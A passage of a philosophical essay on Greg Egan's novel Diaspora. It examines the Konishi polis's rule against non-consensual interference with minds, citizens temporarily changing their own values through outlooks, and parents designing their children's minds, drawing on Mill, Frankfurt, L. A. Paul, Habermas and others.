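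The rule also keeps out people who want to help a citizen who has gone mad. Egan calls this the price of autonomy, "an inalienable right to madness and suffering", which he says is inseparable from the right to solitude and peace. The same barrier protects both rights. If a doctor could get through it, so could anyone who obtained a doctor's access.

Citizens can still influence each other by talking. Blanca, Gabriel and Inoshiro changed the orphan profoundly with a naming game. The friends of a disturbed citizen could try something similar if ve were still listening, but they could not switch off vis pain.

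The barrier is software, so it protects citizens only on machines that run it. Inoshiro mentions that Konishi has backups all over the solar system. Someone who stole a backup could run copies of the citizens under a different operating system, without the barrier. Egan doesn't explain in chapter 1 how Konishi guards against this.

Konishi's rule is stricter than the one John Stuart Mill defended in *On Liberty* (1859), perhaps the best-known argument for leaving people alone. Mill thought that individuals were sovereign over their own bodies and minds, but he applied this only to people "in the maturity of their faculties", which excluded children and anyone else who still needed looking after. He also thought it was acceptable to grab a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. A citizen who is losing vis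 mind without realising it is in much the same position, since ve probably doesn't want to spend 25,000 years in torment.

People in the novel are also free to die if they can still choose to. The New Atlantis discusses a scene near the end in which Orlando's son Paolo decides he has found what he came for and has nothing left to do. Yatima asks whether he is afraid to die alone, but doesn't try to stop him. Paolo briefly takes on an ancestral human form, which starts trembling and sweating, so he changes back and laughs with relief.

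The New Atlantis essay describes this as a kind of Stoicism, since Paolo values having a body but doesn't trust how it makes him feel about death. It also objects that Yatima never questions Paolo's assumption that life loses its value once it offers nothing new. A doctor might want to know more about a patient whose fear of death disappeared when he changed bodies. Paolo belongs to Carter-Zimmerman rather than Konishi, but Yatima respects his decision just as Konishi's rule would require. Yatima could have argued with him and still left the decision to him.

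### When someone cannot ask for help

Human societies usually make an exception for people who can't decide for themselves. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 assumes that an adult can make decisions until someone shows otherwise, and an unwise decision isn't enough to prove that they can't. The test is whether the person can understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to use it, weigh it and communicate a choice. If they can't, others may act in their best interests, but must consider whether something less restrictive would work. Konishi's mad citizen would clearly fail this test, and doctors could treat ver.

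*FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (2015) contains a similar exception for software people. It is a piece of fiction addressed to anyone who wants to run LoadBear, a human mind emulated on a computer. People who want to edit a running LoadBear need its permission, or confirmation from a recognised third party that the edit is necessary. The third party must apply legal principles about when editing a mind without its consent is "the least bad option". Whoever runs LoadBear must also give it uncensored contact with at least one outside body from a list that includes the Government of Canada.

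These rules could save a mad em from centuries of pain. But they depend on the honesty of the computer's owner, who could presumably break the terms and edit the mind anyway. Konishi's citizens don't have to trust anyone in this way.

A defender of Konishi can reply that an exception gives somebody power over other people's minds. Human guardianship shows the danger. In 2008 a California court placed the singer Britney Spears under a conservatorship, run largely by her father, that controlled her money and much of her life. She recorded and performed for much of the time it was in force, yet it lasted until 2021, ending a few months after she told a judge that it was abusive.

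Spears could at least complain, but a guardian with access to a citizen's mind could remove the wish to complain. The citizen would then sincerely tell any inspector that ve was happy with the arrangement. This makes a bad guardian far more dangerous in a polis than on Earth, and it's a good reason to be stricter than human law.

Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson and other computer security experts raised a technical version of the same worry in "Keys Under Doormats" (2015). They argued against giving governments special access to encrypted messages, because any such access would create weaknesses that criminals and hostile states could exploit. A guardian's access to every mind in Konishi would be an even more tempting target.

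Even so, few opponents of guardianship would go as far as Konishi, which would let a person suffer when nobody can discover what they want. In 2014 the United Nations committee on the rights of people with disabilities told governments to replace systems in which one person decides for another with support that helps people decide for themselves. But the committee accepted that sometimes a person's wishes remain unknown even after serious efforts to discover them, and it wanted others to then follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences.

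The polis could also make a much narrower exception, allowing a panel of citizens to pause someone in obvious agony, but not to rewrite vis mind, in the hope of finding a treatment ve would have wanted. That would prevent the worst abuse, since the citizen's opinions would stay intact. But a pause could last for centuries, and a panel could use it to imprison someone it disliked.

Citizens might be able to solve the problem without giving anyone power over them. They can reprogram their exoselves, so a healthy citizen could install a non-sentient monitor that would pause ver, or restore an earlier copy, if vis mind broke down in certain ways. People make similar plans today when they refuse particular treatments in advance or choose someone to decide for them if they become unable to. The arrangement would respect Konishi's rule, because the citizen would have consented to it and the exoself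 would be following the citizen's instructions.

Philosophers use "inalienable" for rights that people can't give away, so perhaps a citizen can't surrender vis right to madness in advance. But Egan says only that intervention without consent is impossible, and a monitor that the citizen installed verself would have vis consent. The practical problems are harder. A disturbed citizen might switch the monitor off, but making that impossible could trap a later, sane self who no longer wanted it. The monitor would also have to tell a deliberate change from a breakdown, which would be difficult with Hermann, who has remade vis personality many times.

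Despite these problems, Konishi could easily put a simple monitor in every new exoself and let citizens remove it. Egan doesn't say in chapter 1 whether anyone has tried. If it worked, it could prevent much of the suffering that he calls the price of autonomy.

### Full rights from the first moment

Yatima receives all these protections at once. Until a moment earlier the conceptory could have ended ver for good, but now no one else can even adjust vis exoself. Blanca says, "Welcome to Konishi, Citizen Yatima," Inoshiro repeats the challenge before adding a sullen welcome, and Gabriel welcomes ver to the Coalition. Yatima takes no notice of the ceremony because ve is wondering who is thinking vis thoughts.

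Human children gain control over their lives more gradually. In England, since the House of Lords decided the *Gillick* case in 1985, a child under 16 has been able to consent to medical treatment if they understand it well enough. Courts can still override a child who refuses treatment, and parents make most other decisions until the child is older. Konishi citizens don't go through a stage like this. A citizen who has just discovered that ve exists has the same authority over vis mind as Hermann, who has lived since the 21st century.

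Yatima could damage verself by experimenting with an exoself ve doesn't understand. Vis ignorance probably gives ver some protection, because ve has to learn how to reprogram the exoself first. But vis seed also contains a thousand untested codes, and some faults might appear only after the conceptory has given up its power to act.

A period of guardianship would take very little of the polis's time. At full speed, a year of Yatima's experience takes about eleven hours outside, and eighteen years take just over eight days. The main argument against it is that a guardian would need access to the new citizen's exoself, so Konishi would have to build a means of access that it has ruled out for everyone else. A gentler arrangement might give each new citizen a teacher with no special access. Yatima later finds one in Radiya, who introduces ver to abstract mathematics, but in chapter 1 nobody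 has a duty to teach ver anything.

The same limits apply to families. Relatives can embarrass or nag a citizen, but they can't confine ver or change vis character. Inoshiro boasts of having five parents and five part-siblings, who share some of vis parentage. When ve suggests naming the orphan "idiot", Blanca calls ver "little part-sibling" and threatens to show ver memories, presumably embarrassing ones of Inoshiro's own early days. Inoshiro carries on being rude to the orphan.

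The same is true of public disapproval. The New Atlantis notes that taking on a sex, as Gabriel has, is one of the few things that many people in the novel find revolting. Yet Gabriel stays male and remains Blanca's lover. In a human society with the same prejudice, a doctor might have tried to cure him or a court might have punished him.

### What a charter asks

A charter sets out what a polis is for and how it regards other polises and the physical world. Citizens are supposed to respect it, but Konishi's operating system protects every citizen from interference equally, even one who finds the charter ridiculous.

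In Konishi, where mathematics comes first, Yatima spends much of vis early life in the Truth Mines, a virtual world built from theorems. Call to Reason describes ver as ready to spend eternity there.

Konishi's citizens also dislike simulated touch, which they regard as a violation of autonomy. This makes more sense in a scape than it would on Earth, because icons have no natural solidity. When the orphan lands on top of Blanca during their game of chase, the two icons overlap. If citizens made their icons solid, one could block another's path or push ver aside, which nobody had needed to worry about before.

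Carter-Zimmerman's citizens disagree with Konishi about physics and bodies. According to Call to Reason, they think only the real universe deserves serious study, and they use virtual worlds mainly to understand it or for entertainment. They normally have tangible bodies in their scapes, so a handshake that would be an intrusion in Konishi is unremarkable there. Someone who moves to Carter-Zimmerman knowing its customs has arguably agreed to such contact, as a rugby player agrees to tackles.

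Ashton-Laval is as inward-looking as Konishi, but its citizens care about art, especially art that doesn't last. Inoshiro visits often and tries to interest Yatima in the art there. Inoshiro remains a citizen of Konishi, so citizens can evidently respect a charter without sharing all the tastes it reflects.

The citizens of Lokhande, who watch continents drift, differ from other citizens mainly in how they treat time. A continent that moves five centimetres a year has moved only about 45 metres in the 910 years since the polises started their clock in 2065. To see it move at a slow walking pace, a citizen would have to experience those years in 45 seconds.

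At that speed, getting Lokhande's consent would be nearly impossible. One second of ver experience would last about twenty years, so a five-second question would take a century to ask. Unless ve agreed to speed up, other people would have to either wait or act without ver. The rule against interfering with a mind would still protect ver, but ve could have no say in events that unfolded over days or decades.

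### Leaving one polis for another

A citizen who disagrees with a charter can move to another polis. Yatima leaves Konishi for Carter-Zimmerman after the disaster on Earth, when ve comes to share Carter-Zimmerman's view that people need to understand the physical universe because it can evidently produce dangers nobody predicted. In Konishi, ve would have had to interest people in a subject most of them had chosen to ignore. Carter-Zimmerman's citizens later set out on a voyage, hoping to find what Danny Reviews calls "some kind of certainty about the future".

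Easy emigration answers an old objection to the idea that people consent to a government by staying under it. In "Of the Original Contract" (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume compared this to saying that a man who was carried onto a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority by staying aboard, even though he could leave only by jumping into the sea. Yatima didn't choose to start life in Konishi either, but ve can move to another polis and keep vis mind, vis friends and the ability to visit. Vis decision to stay is therefore better evidence of consent than the man's, at least once ve knows about the alternatives.

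The economist Albert Hirschman showed in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that leaving an organisation can also harm those who remain. When leaving is easy, the people who care most about a problem may go first instead of staying to complain and improve things, and the organisation loses its best critics. Every citizen who leaves Konishi because of its indifference to the physical world makes it slightly more indifferent. This may suit the citizens who stay, but it also makes them less likely to notice a physical danger.

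A new polis might not have the same protections, either. Egan describes the rule against intervention as part of Konishi's software, and says that many other polises create their citizens differently. He doesn't say in chapter 1 that they all build in the same rule. A citizen who moves will be running on the new polis's operating system, so a sensible citizen would want to know what it allows before moving.

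Emigration also doesn't help citizens who are too damaged to authorise treatment, since they can't authorise a move either. Even if a polis a few milliseconds away had better rules for helping them, nobody else could send them there.

### Who makes the rules

In chapter 1, Egan shows no votes, courts or procedure for amending a charter. He writes that "the citizens of Konishi" programmed the conceptory to err on the side of caution, but he doesn't explain which citizens did it, how they agreed or what happened to anyone who objected. He also doesn't say who wrote the definition of self-awareness that determines when a mind becomes safe from termination.

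In his synopsis of the novel, Egan is equally brief about how the later voyage began, writing only that the survivors "resolve" to find the cause of the disaster. Most of Carter-Zimmerman's citizens take part, along with volunteers from other polises, so individuals seem to have had a choice about going. The synopsis doesn't explain how they decided on the plan.

Konishi needs fewer courts than a human city because its citizens can't assault or impersonate each other. But leaving each citizen alone can't settle decisions that affect everyone, such as when to replace the hardware and how many untested codes to give an orphan.

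The strength of the rule against intervention also depends on whether citizens can vote to change the operating system. If they can, a large enough majority could allow intervention in other people's minds, and the rule is closer to an ordinary law than Egan suggests. If they can't, whoever wrote the software has decided for every later citizen that nobody may intervene to rescue someone who has gone mad.

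## Temporary changes of values: Yatima and the outlooks

Nobody in Konishi can alter another citizen's mind without consent, but citizens can alter their own almost however they like. One way is to run an outlook, a program in the exoself that strengthens chosen values, tastes or beliefs. Danny Reviews describes outlooks as a way for citizens to modify their motivations directly. A citizen might run one for an hour to enjoy a work of art, or for centuries to stay devoted to mathematics.

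An outlook alters the values a citizen uses to judge it, which complicates consent even though the same person proposes the change and agrees to it. Someone who agrees to start an outlook may later use quite different standards to decide whether to stop it.

### Why long lives need anchors

Egan explains in chapter 2 that any mind modelled broadly on a flesher's is liable to drift, meaning that even its most cherished goals and values decay over time. Fleshers need flexible minds, and they die before the flexibility does much harm. But after about a dozen flesher lifetimes, even a strong personality tends to disintegrate.

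If a lifetime is eighty years, a dozen lifetimes last 960 years, which a citizen at full speed lives through in about fourteen months of outside time. The decay could be hard to notice because no single lifetime would bring a dramatic change. If a value keeps 90 per cent of its strength through each lifetime, only 28 per cent is left after twelve.

People today underestimate how much they will change. In "The End of History Illusion" (2013), the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson asked more than 19,000 adults either how much their personalities, values and tastes had changed in the past ten years or how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people expected less change than those ten years older remembered. A citizen who made the same mistake would see no need for an anchor until the value ve wanted to keep had faded.

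The founders of the polises could have solved this by building stabilisers into every mind. None of them did, because they feared that their descendants would turn into tribes of "self-perpetuating monomaniacs". A stabiliser would protect whatever values the founders chose, and later citizens would be unlikely to remove it, since it would be designed to stop them from wanting to.

The founders thought it safer to let each citizen choose an anchor if ve felt the need for one. Some citizens will choose badly, but they won't all make the same mistake. Outlooks also let people briefly try out unfamiliar values, though Egan treats this as almost a side effect.

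Konishi's founders fixed one value for everybody by building the rule about consent into the operating system, where changes in a citizen's values can't affect it. Even a citizen who stops caring about other people's autonomy altogether can't violate it.

### Hashim's artwork

Inoshiro wants Yatima to see a new piece by the artist Hashim, and says ve will need a particular outlook to appreciate it. Yatima would rather be in the Truth Mines.

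*Recovered Writing* (Ellis, 2014), an essay on self-creation in Egan's fiction, quotes the novel's description of outlooks as packages of values and aesthetics. Many build on "ancestral reasons-to-be-cheerful" that citizens inherited from fleshers, such as a liking for regular rhythms, new things, gossip, company or silence. The changes they make range from trivial matters of taste to the foundations of a person's morality.

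Yatima checks what Inoshiro has said about the outlook. Vis exoself copies the outlook, inspects it and draws two maps of the parts of vis mind it would affect, one before the change and one after. Each map is a net with a ball at every junction. The balls stand for symbols, the structures that carry meanings in a citizen's mind, and a bigger ball means a more powerful symbol.

The symbol for death grows tenfold. When Yatima complains, Inoshiro retorts that this looks like a lot only because the symbol was so underdeveloped to begin with. They may both have a point. A young citizen with backups all over the solar system has had few reasons to think about death, so the symbol could still be very small after growing tenfold. But the maps don't show how large it ought to be.

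The exoself also estimates the risk of parasitism, meaning that the outlook might take hold of Yatima's mind and keep itself running. If Yatima runs the outlook for a few kilotau, perhaps forty minutes of vis own time, ve should be able to stop, though this is not certain.

The piece is about to start, and Inoshiro is impatient. When Yatima runs the outlook, a streak of cloud, some distant trees and the wind in the grass suddenly stand out from everything else. The effect soon dies down, but ve still feels "distinctly modified". Ve tells Inoshiro, "I'm still myself. I think," and Inoshiro replies that this is a pity.

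The artwork moves Yatima, and some of the feeling lingers afterwards, but ve still wants to spend vis life exploring mathematics.

Ellis considers this the least harmful of the changes he discusses, and contrasts Yatima's caution with Inoshiro's eagerness to try anything. Yatima was careful, though ve also rushed the decision to please a friend. A doctor who rushed a patient's consent would deserve some criticism, but here the stakes were low enough, and the check thorough enough, that the hurry didn't matter much.

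Ellis explains the episode using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between levels of desire, from "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as to eat or to watch the clouds. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire. A second-order volition is stronger, because it is a desire for a particular desire to determine what one does. Frankfurt thought that second-order volitions were essential to being a person, and Ellis argues that people exercise their freedom when they alter themselves to match these volitions.

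Another of Frankfurt's examples, a doctor who treats drug addicts, fits Yatima better. The doctor wants to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients, but he doesn't want the craving to make him take it. Similarly, Yatima wants to feel what Hashim's audience feels without living by it. Ve consented to experience another set of values temporarily, so an outlook that changed vis vocation would have gone beyond what ve agreed to.

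Some people would object that feelings produced this way are a cheat. If Yatima wants to appreciate art about death, perhaps ve should learn to do so slowly, by thinking and talking about it. Ellis quotes DeGrazia's reply to a similar complaint about Marina, a woman who isn't ill but takes medicine to change her personality. DeGrazia thought the shortcut would still be authentic, because Marina's own values and idea of herself led her to choose it.

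The complaint is weaker still in Konishi. A conversation changes a citizen by altering the symbols in vis mind, as a naming game once did to the orphan, and an outlook alters the same symbols more quickly. A conversation gives a citizen time to notice a change and resist it, but an outlook takes effect all at once, so Yatima has to do most of the checking beforehand.

### The limits of the safeguards

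Yatima has three kinds of protection. Ve can inspect the outlook, ve has a prediction of its effects, and ve can switch it off.

Inspecting the maps protects Yatima from crude deception. If Inoshiro had offered an outlook that made people worship Hashim, the maps would probably have shown an enormous symbol for Hashim. They show less clearly how the altered symbols will interact. A stronger symbol for death might make Yatima kinder to fleshers, or frightened for verself, depending on what else it becomes linked to.

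The exoself can't perfectly predict how an outlook will affect Yatima, for the same reason that the conceptory can't safely test a mind seed. The only sure method may be to run a copy of Yatima with the outlook installed, and if the outlook proved parasitic, the copy would be its victim. So the exoself has to estimate, and Yatima has to accept some risk.

The off switch has a different weakness. Yatima can always stop the outlook, because nobody else can reprogram vis exoself, but ve has to want to stop it, and the outlook changes what ve wants. A parasitic outlook could keep running by removing any wish to press the switch. The novel later includes an outlook that nobody who runs it ever chooses to leave.

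A short run reduces this risk, because the new values have less time to spread into memories and habits. A timer might also help, but a citizen who loved the new values could reset it. Yatima might ask Inoshiro to come back after an hour and argue with ver, but Inoshiro couldn't make Yatima stop and isn't well suited to the role.

### Can a trial run settle the question?

Even with perfect safeguards, Yatima wouldn't know whether the new values were worth having. The philosopher L. A. Paul discussed this kind of problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). People usually make a decision by imagining each outcome, judging how much they would value it and allowing for how likely it is. Paul thinks this method fails for some experiences.

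In her best-known example, someone gets the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have already done it say they love it, but that no human can understand what it is like. Becoming a vampire would be *epistemically* transformative, because it would teach the person something they couldn't learn in any other way, and *personally* transformative, because it would change what they cared about most. They can't work out how good the new life would be for them, or assume that their present preferences will still matter to them once they have it.

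Yatima's maps don't entirely remove the first difficulty. In "Epiphenomenal Qualia" (1982), the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. He argued that she would learn something new when she first saw a red object. Yatima can likewise know that a symbol will grow tenfold without knowing how that will feel.

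Still, Yatima is better placed than Mary, because ve already has a symbol for death and knows what it is like when an idea becomes more important to ver. Ve can probably guess roughly what the outlook will be like, just as someone who has eaten a mild curry can guess at a hotter one. An outlook that gave ver a wholly new kind of feeling would be much harder to imagine.

Yatima can also ask people who have tried an outlook. The philosophers Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa argued in "Expecting the Unexpected" (2015) that other people's reports can help someone make a rational choice about an experience they can't imagine. This is how many people decide whether to have children or move abroad.

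Users' reports are less reliable for outlooks. A citizen who is still running an outlook judges it by the values it supplies, so users would praise any outlook that made them adore it. Former users' reports are more reliable, but the most parasitic outlooks would have no former users. A cautious citizen might therefore reasonably avoid any outlook that nobody ever seems to have given up.

After the artwork, Yatima knows from a trial run what it is like to see the world with a stronger sense of death, which neither maps nor friends could have taught ver. If ve were wondering whether to keep the outlook, however, ve would still have to decide whether to trust the opinion ve held while running it or the one ve held afterwards. Ve might want to keep the outlook while it was running, then remember the same feelings as sentimental after stopping it.

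The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that people facing such choices should give some weight to the values of their past, present and future selves. Suppose Yatima would give a life of mathematics 10 points and a life of art 2 without the outlook, but 4 and 9 with it. If both sets of values count equally, mathematics wins by 7 points to 5.5. If the altered values get 70 per cent of the weight, art wins by 6.9 to 5.8.

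The choice therefore depends on the weights, which the trial can't supply. Pettigrew's method also works poorly when people can design their future selves. An outlook that made Yatima give art a million points would win under almost any weighting, but few people would call that a good reason to install it. The method works better for human beings, who usually can't choose how strongly they will come to like something.

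Egan had already written about a temporary change of values that goes badly wrong. In "Axiomatic", which Ellis discusses alongside *Diaspora*, Mark Carver wants to kill the man who murdered his wife, but believes too firmly that killing is wrong to do it. He buys a brain implant that will make him believe for three days that human life is nothing special. It works, and he kills the man. The implant also makes his love for his wife and his five years of grief seem absurd, which he finds an enormous relief.

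The implant then shuts itself off as he had planned. His old beliefs return, but he remembers the peace he felt without them and decides to make the change permanent. Part of him still finds this repugnant, but he knows the repugnance won't last.

Carver's change of values had a time limit and ended with a return to his old ones, but this didn't protect him. He was grieving, so the new values may have captured him more easily than they would Yatima, whose ordinary life contains something ve loves. His case still weakens the idea that a person can try out a set of values and then judge them from exactly where they started, because the person will remember the trial and the memory may change the decision.

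Paul suggests that people facing a transformative choice should ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like. This suits the Hashim episode well, because Yatima can value the discovery for its own sake and gives up very little to make it. The question is less helpful to someone deciding whether to keep an outlook for a thousand years, who already knows what it is like and now has to live with it.

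### The miners and the Star Puppies

Citizens who explore the Truth Mines can run an outlook that keeps them devoted to mathematics. Yatima thinks of it as "more like a spine than a straitjacket". A miner with this outlook can still choose which theorems to study, make friends and change vis mind about many things.

This is much closer to what the founders had in mind than the Hashim outlook was. It strengthens a value that the miner already has and wants to be guided by. In Frankfurt's terms, the miner has a second-order volition, while Yatima at the artwork only wanted to feel something for a while.

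An outlook that constrained a citizen effectively enough might also convince ver that it was a support. Yatima fell in love with mathematics without any outlook, which counts in vis favour. A miner could also switch the outlook off occasionally to see whether ve still wanted to go back to work. Because drift takes centuries, a short break would reveal little about what the miner would have become without the outlook. A long break would reveal more, but would expose ver to the drift that the outlook was supposed to prevent.

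The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that a very long life would go wrong in one of two ways. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), he discussed a fictional woman who has been 42 for three hundred years and has become bored, cold and indifferent. Williams argued that someone whose character stays the same will eventually run out of experiences that mean anything to them. Someone whose character keeps changing may avoid boredom, but it is unclear why they should care now about their distant future.

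An outlook that prevents drift, the second of these dangers, may bring back the first. The miners have probably chosen the best subject for avoiding both, mathematics, because nobody will ever run out of theorems. An outlook that anchored someone to a single piece of music would be much riskier.

The Star Puppies, a group of travellers, use outlooks to deal with boredom. When Carter-Zimmerman sends copies of itself to the stars, most citizens on board suspend themselves until they arrive. The Star Puppies experience the whole flight in real time. They take the forms of creatures adapted to space, live in a scape that represents the ship's hull, and run outlooks that keep them sane and constantly delighted by the universe.

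The stars that delight them are real, so they aren't hiding from reality. Nobody is forcing them to choose between joy and misery, since they could sleep through the journey like everybody else. Years of an almost unchanging view would probably be unbearable to someone with ordinary flesher tastes, but their different tastes make it a pleasure, and it harms nobody.

But people use boredom and disappointment to find out that they have made a mistake, so a constantly joyful Star Puppy who would have been happier asleep has no way to notice. An outlook that made the flight *usually* enjoyable would still let them reconsider. Constant joy may be reasonable for a voyage with a fixed end, but making it permanent would be harder to defend, because the joy would no longer depend on anything that happened.

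The Star Puppies also cast doubt on Paolo's reason for dying, that nothing new is left for him. The New Atlantis traces his need for novelty to Romanticism, quoting the critic Edward Mendelson, who argues that almost no one connected repetition with boredom until two hundred years ago. If that is right, Paolo's boredom reflects one set of values among many. He could presumably run an outlook that made him enjoy familiar things. He may have good reasons to refuse, but he can't say that nothing in the universe could still interest him.

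### Deciding what to want

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel discussed the Hashim episode in an interview with Warburton in *Science Fiction and Philosophy*. He said that people in the novel can adopt a new view of the world for a while and then shed it, and that this raises "the existentialists' question in its purest form". In his view, the central idea of existentialism is that people are free to work out what they value and to pursue it.

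Humans have this freedom only within narrow limits. Warburton remarked that at 59 he could decide to become the best concert violinist ever, but would find it very hard. A citizen has the time to learn the violin and can also strengthen vis love of music, or stop wanting to be the best. In a short recommendation of the novel, Schwitzgebel asks what people "can and should" want once they can change their values at will.

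Egan explored an extreme version in his story "Reasons to Be Cheerful", published the same year as *Diaspora*. Medical treatment has left the narrator unable to feel happiness, so doctors replace the damaged part of his brain with an artificial one based on data from four thousand dead men. At first he likes nearly everything equally. He then gets controls that let him adjust how much pleasure each thing gives him, and has to decide what to enjoy without any tastes of his own to guide him. *Philosophers Recommend Science Fiction*, Schwitzgebel's compilation of recommendations from 39 philosophers and two novelists, includes the story.

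His difficulty suggests a limit to the existentialists' idea. In a 1945 lecture, Jean-Paul Sartre described a student torn between joining the Free French and staying with his mother, who depended on him. Sartre told him that he was free and had to choose. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor replied in "What Is Human Agency?" (1977) that the student faced a dilemma only because both his mother and his country already mattered to him. If he could make them matter just by choosing, he could also make one of them stop mattering, and the dilemma would end.

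A citizen in the student's position could end the conflict by running an outlook that made vis mother matter less. Most readers would probably think ve had dodged the decision. Ve would also need a reason to weaken that attachment rather than the other, and the reason would have to come from values ve hadn't yet changed. Yatima's freedom to change vis values is useful to ver because ve already cares about something. Vis love of mathematics gives ver a way to judge Hashim's outlook, and vis affection for Inoshiro gives ver a reason to try it.

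Schwitzgebel told Warburton that Egan describes possibilities without committing himself to any of them. Warburton mentioned Bernard Suits's *The Grasshopper* (1978), in which people who lack nothing have nothing worthwhile left to do except play games. Schwitzgebel thought *Diaspora* moved a little in that direction, but not all the way. The Truth Mines are one reason he might hesitate, since citizens can't make a false theorem true by wanting it, whereas chess players can change the rules and have a different game.

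### What stays the same

Yatima's interest in mathematics gives ver a way to think about a mind that can change everything about itself. An early lesson in the novel is on the Gauss–Bonnet theorem, which concerns the curvature of surfaces.

A sphere of radius *r* has a curvature of 1/*r*² at every point and an area of 4π*r*². Multiplying the two gives a total curvature of 4π, whatever the radius. If the sphere doubles in size, each point is only a quarter as curved, but there is four times as much surface. Squashing the sphere into an egg makes some parts more curved and others less, but the total is still 4π. A ring-shaped surface has a total curvature of zero, and stretching it doesn't change that. Mathematicians call a quantity that stays the same under such changes an *invariant*. This one depends on the surface's basic form, and only tearing or gluing can alter it.

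A citizen can ask a similar question about verself. Outlooks can enlarge some symbols and shrink others, and a citizen can redesign vis icon, move to another polis or rework vis whole personality, as Hermann has. If something stays the same throughout, it might explain why the later citizen is still the same person and why vis earlier consent should still count.

In the novel's prologue, Yatima and Paolo are following the Transmuters, an alien species, and Yatima wonders how to explain to them why ve has come so far. Ve thinks the answer lies among very simple and very small things. Ve also thinks about stories from before the Introdus, which treated individuals as being as indivisible as quarks, and knows that vis own history won't fit that pattern.

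In the final chapter, "Invariance", the pursuit is over and Paolo has decided to die. Yatima considers doing the same, but says, "I'm not ready to stop. Not yet." Ve turns back to mathematics, and the novel ends as ve begins looking for the invariants of consciousness, the features of vis mind that have stayed the same since the conceptory was growing ver.

Egan therefore answers the question partly through what Yatima does. The orphan that became Yatima had a drive to find patterns before it had a name, and Yatima is still looking for them after an immense journey. Vis curiosity is a good candidate for an invariant, and so is vis ability to think about vis own thoughts, which made ver a citizen.

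Neither would prove much on its own, because something that has never changed so far might still change tomorrow if Yatima ran an outlook that suppressed vis curiosity. The Gauss–Bonnet theorem is stronger because it rules out any change in a surface's total curvature however someone bends it, and no one in the novel has a theorem like that about minds.

An invariant can also be too general to identify anyone. A sphere and an egg have the same total curvature, and every citizen of Konishi shares the architecture that the infrastructure fields build. If only that architecture survives every possible change, Yatima has it in common with Inoshiro and Hermann, so it can't explain what makes ver Yatima. Ve could alter the things that do distinguish ver, such as vis memories and vis love of the Truth Mines.

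Lit Hub's *In Praise of the Info Dump* compares the novel with *Jane Eyre* and *Bleak House*, whose orphans find their place by taking on the values of the society around them. Yatima ends up very far from any society, with nobody left to offer ver an outlook or talk ver out of one, and goes back to the subject ve chose when ve was a few days old.

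## Children designed by their parents: polis families, bridgers and dream apes

Yatima could inspect Hashim's outlook before running it and switch it off afterwards, but nobody can inspect the mind they start life with, because other people choose it, or leave it to chance, before there is anyone to ask. Parents in Konishi can pick their children's traits from settings the conceptory has already tested. In Atlanta, a community of fleshers called the bridgers gives children minds that are intermediate between other people's. The ancestors of the dream apes, another group of fleshers, removed most of their descendants' capacity for language.

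For all these children, a good deal depends on whether they can change the result once they are old enough to want to.

### Families in Konishi

In chapter 1, Egan writes that a child in Konishi resembles its parents in some ways, has some traits that they asked for and gets the rest by chance. The parents' choices affect only the trait fields, because every citizen has the same infrastructure.

A single parent who wanted a child entirely in vis own image could get nearly a younger copy of verself. With more parents, each contributes less to the child. If parents contributed equally, Inoshiro would get about a fifth of vis traits from each of vis five parents. A child of twenty parents would get 5 per cent from each, slightly less than people inherit on average from a great-great-grandparent. Twenty parents would also have to agree on what to ask for, so the child would be less likely to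 live out one person's plan.

In chapter 3, Inoshiro unexpectedly develops a sense of touch in a borrowed robot body and wonders whether this is a "family weakness", because vis part-sibling Blanca has taken an embodied lover. Blanca's parents disapprove of the relationship, so parents who had a say in a child's temperament can evidently still dislike how the child acts on it.

Polises that assemble new citizens from ready-made parts probably give parents more control than Konishi does. A builder can examine each part before using it and adjust the finished mind until the parts fit together, while a Konishi mind develops partly in response to what it encounters in the womb.

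The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought the difference between growing and making was morally important. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), he argued that people can see themselves as shaping their own lives partly because nobody else designed them. Parents also influence children by bringing them up, but they do this largely by talking, so a teenager can answer back in a way that isn't possible with a gene the parents chose. The relationship is also permanently unequal, since the child can never design the parents in return. Habermas made an exception for preventing serious illness, because parents can reasonably assume that the child would have agreed.

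His first point is weaker in Konishi, where citizens control their exoselves. If Inoshiro's parents had ordered a love of silence, ve could remove it. Ve would make that decision with a mind vis parents had helped to choose, but humans judge their upbringing in much the same way. The inequality remains, because Inoshiro's parents chose vis starting point and ve will never choose theirs.

By Habermas's standard, the orphan Yatima is freer than Inoshiro, who boasts of having five parents, because the conceptory chose Yatima's traits at random rather than to suit a parent's wishes. Habermas might have thought Yatima's position was better, apart from the risk of the untested codes.

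The philosopher Julian Savulescu would want Konishi's parents to leave less to chance. In "Procreative Beneficence" (2001), he argued that people should choose, of the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. If a couple has two embryos and only one is prone to asthma, they have a reason to pick the other, though nobody should force them to. By his reasoning, if one code in a trait field made citizens prone to despair and another didn't, parents would have a good reason to avoid the first.

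His principle gives less guidance about artistic taste, where no setting is obviously best. It could also make children more alike. The philosopher Robert Sparrow objected in "A Not-So-New Eugenics" (2011) that parents with the same information would tend to choose the same sort of child. Konishi's parents all use the same maps, and its founders worried about stagnation, so leaving some traits to chance may be good for the polis even when it isn't the safest choice for a particular child.

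### Ordering a compliant child

Parents might also choose traits for their own convenience. In chapter 3, Yatima remembers Inoshiro joking that the conceptory had finally found the settings for "the ultimate in willing mine fodder", and that parents would be asking for "compliant 'Yatima' settings" for the next ten gigatau. Ten gigatau is about four months outside the polis, but a citizen experiences it as centuries.

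Parents could really do this once the conceptory had mapped Yatima's codes. The child would probably enjoy the Truth Mines and have no complaints, so it is harder to say what would be wrong with the parents' choice. A post by rgb on the Effective Altruism Forum quotes Lucius Caviola on this "happy servants" problem. Caviola notes that some utilitarians would accept keeping contented artificial servants, then asks readers to imagine people genetically engineered to want to serve. He thinks this would feel wrong even if they were happy.

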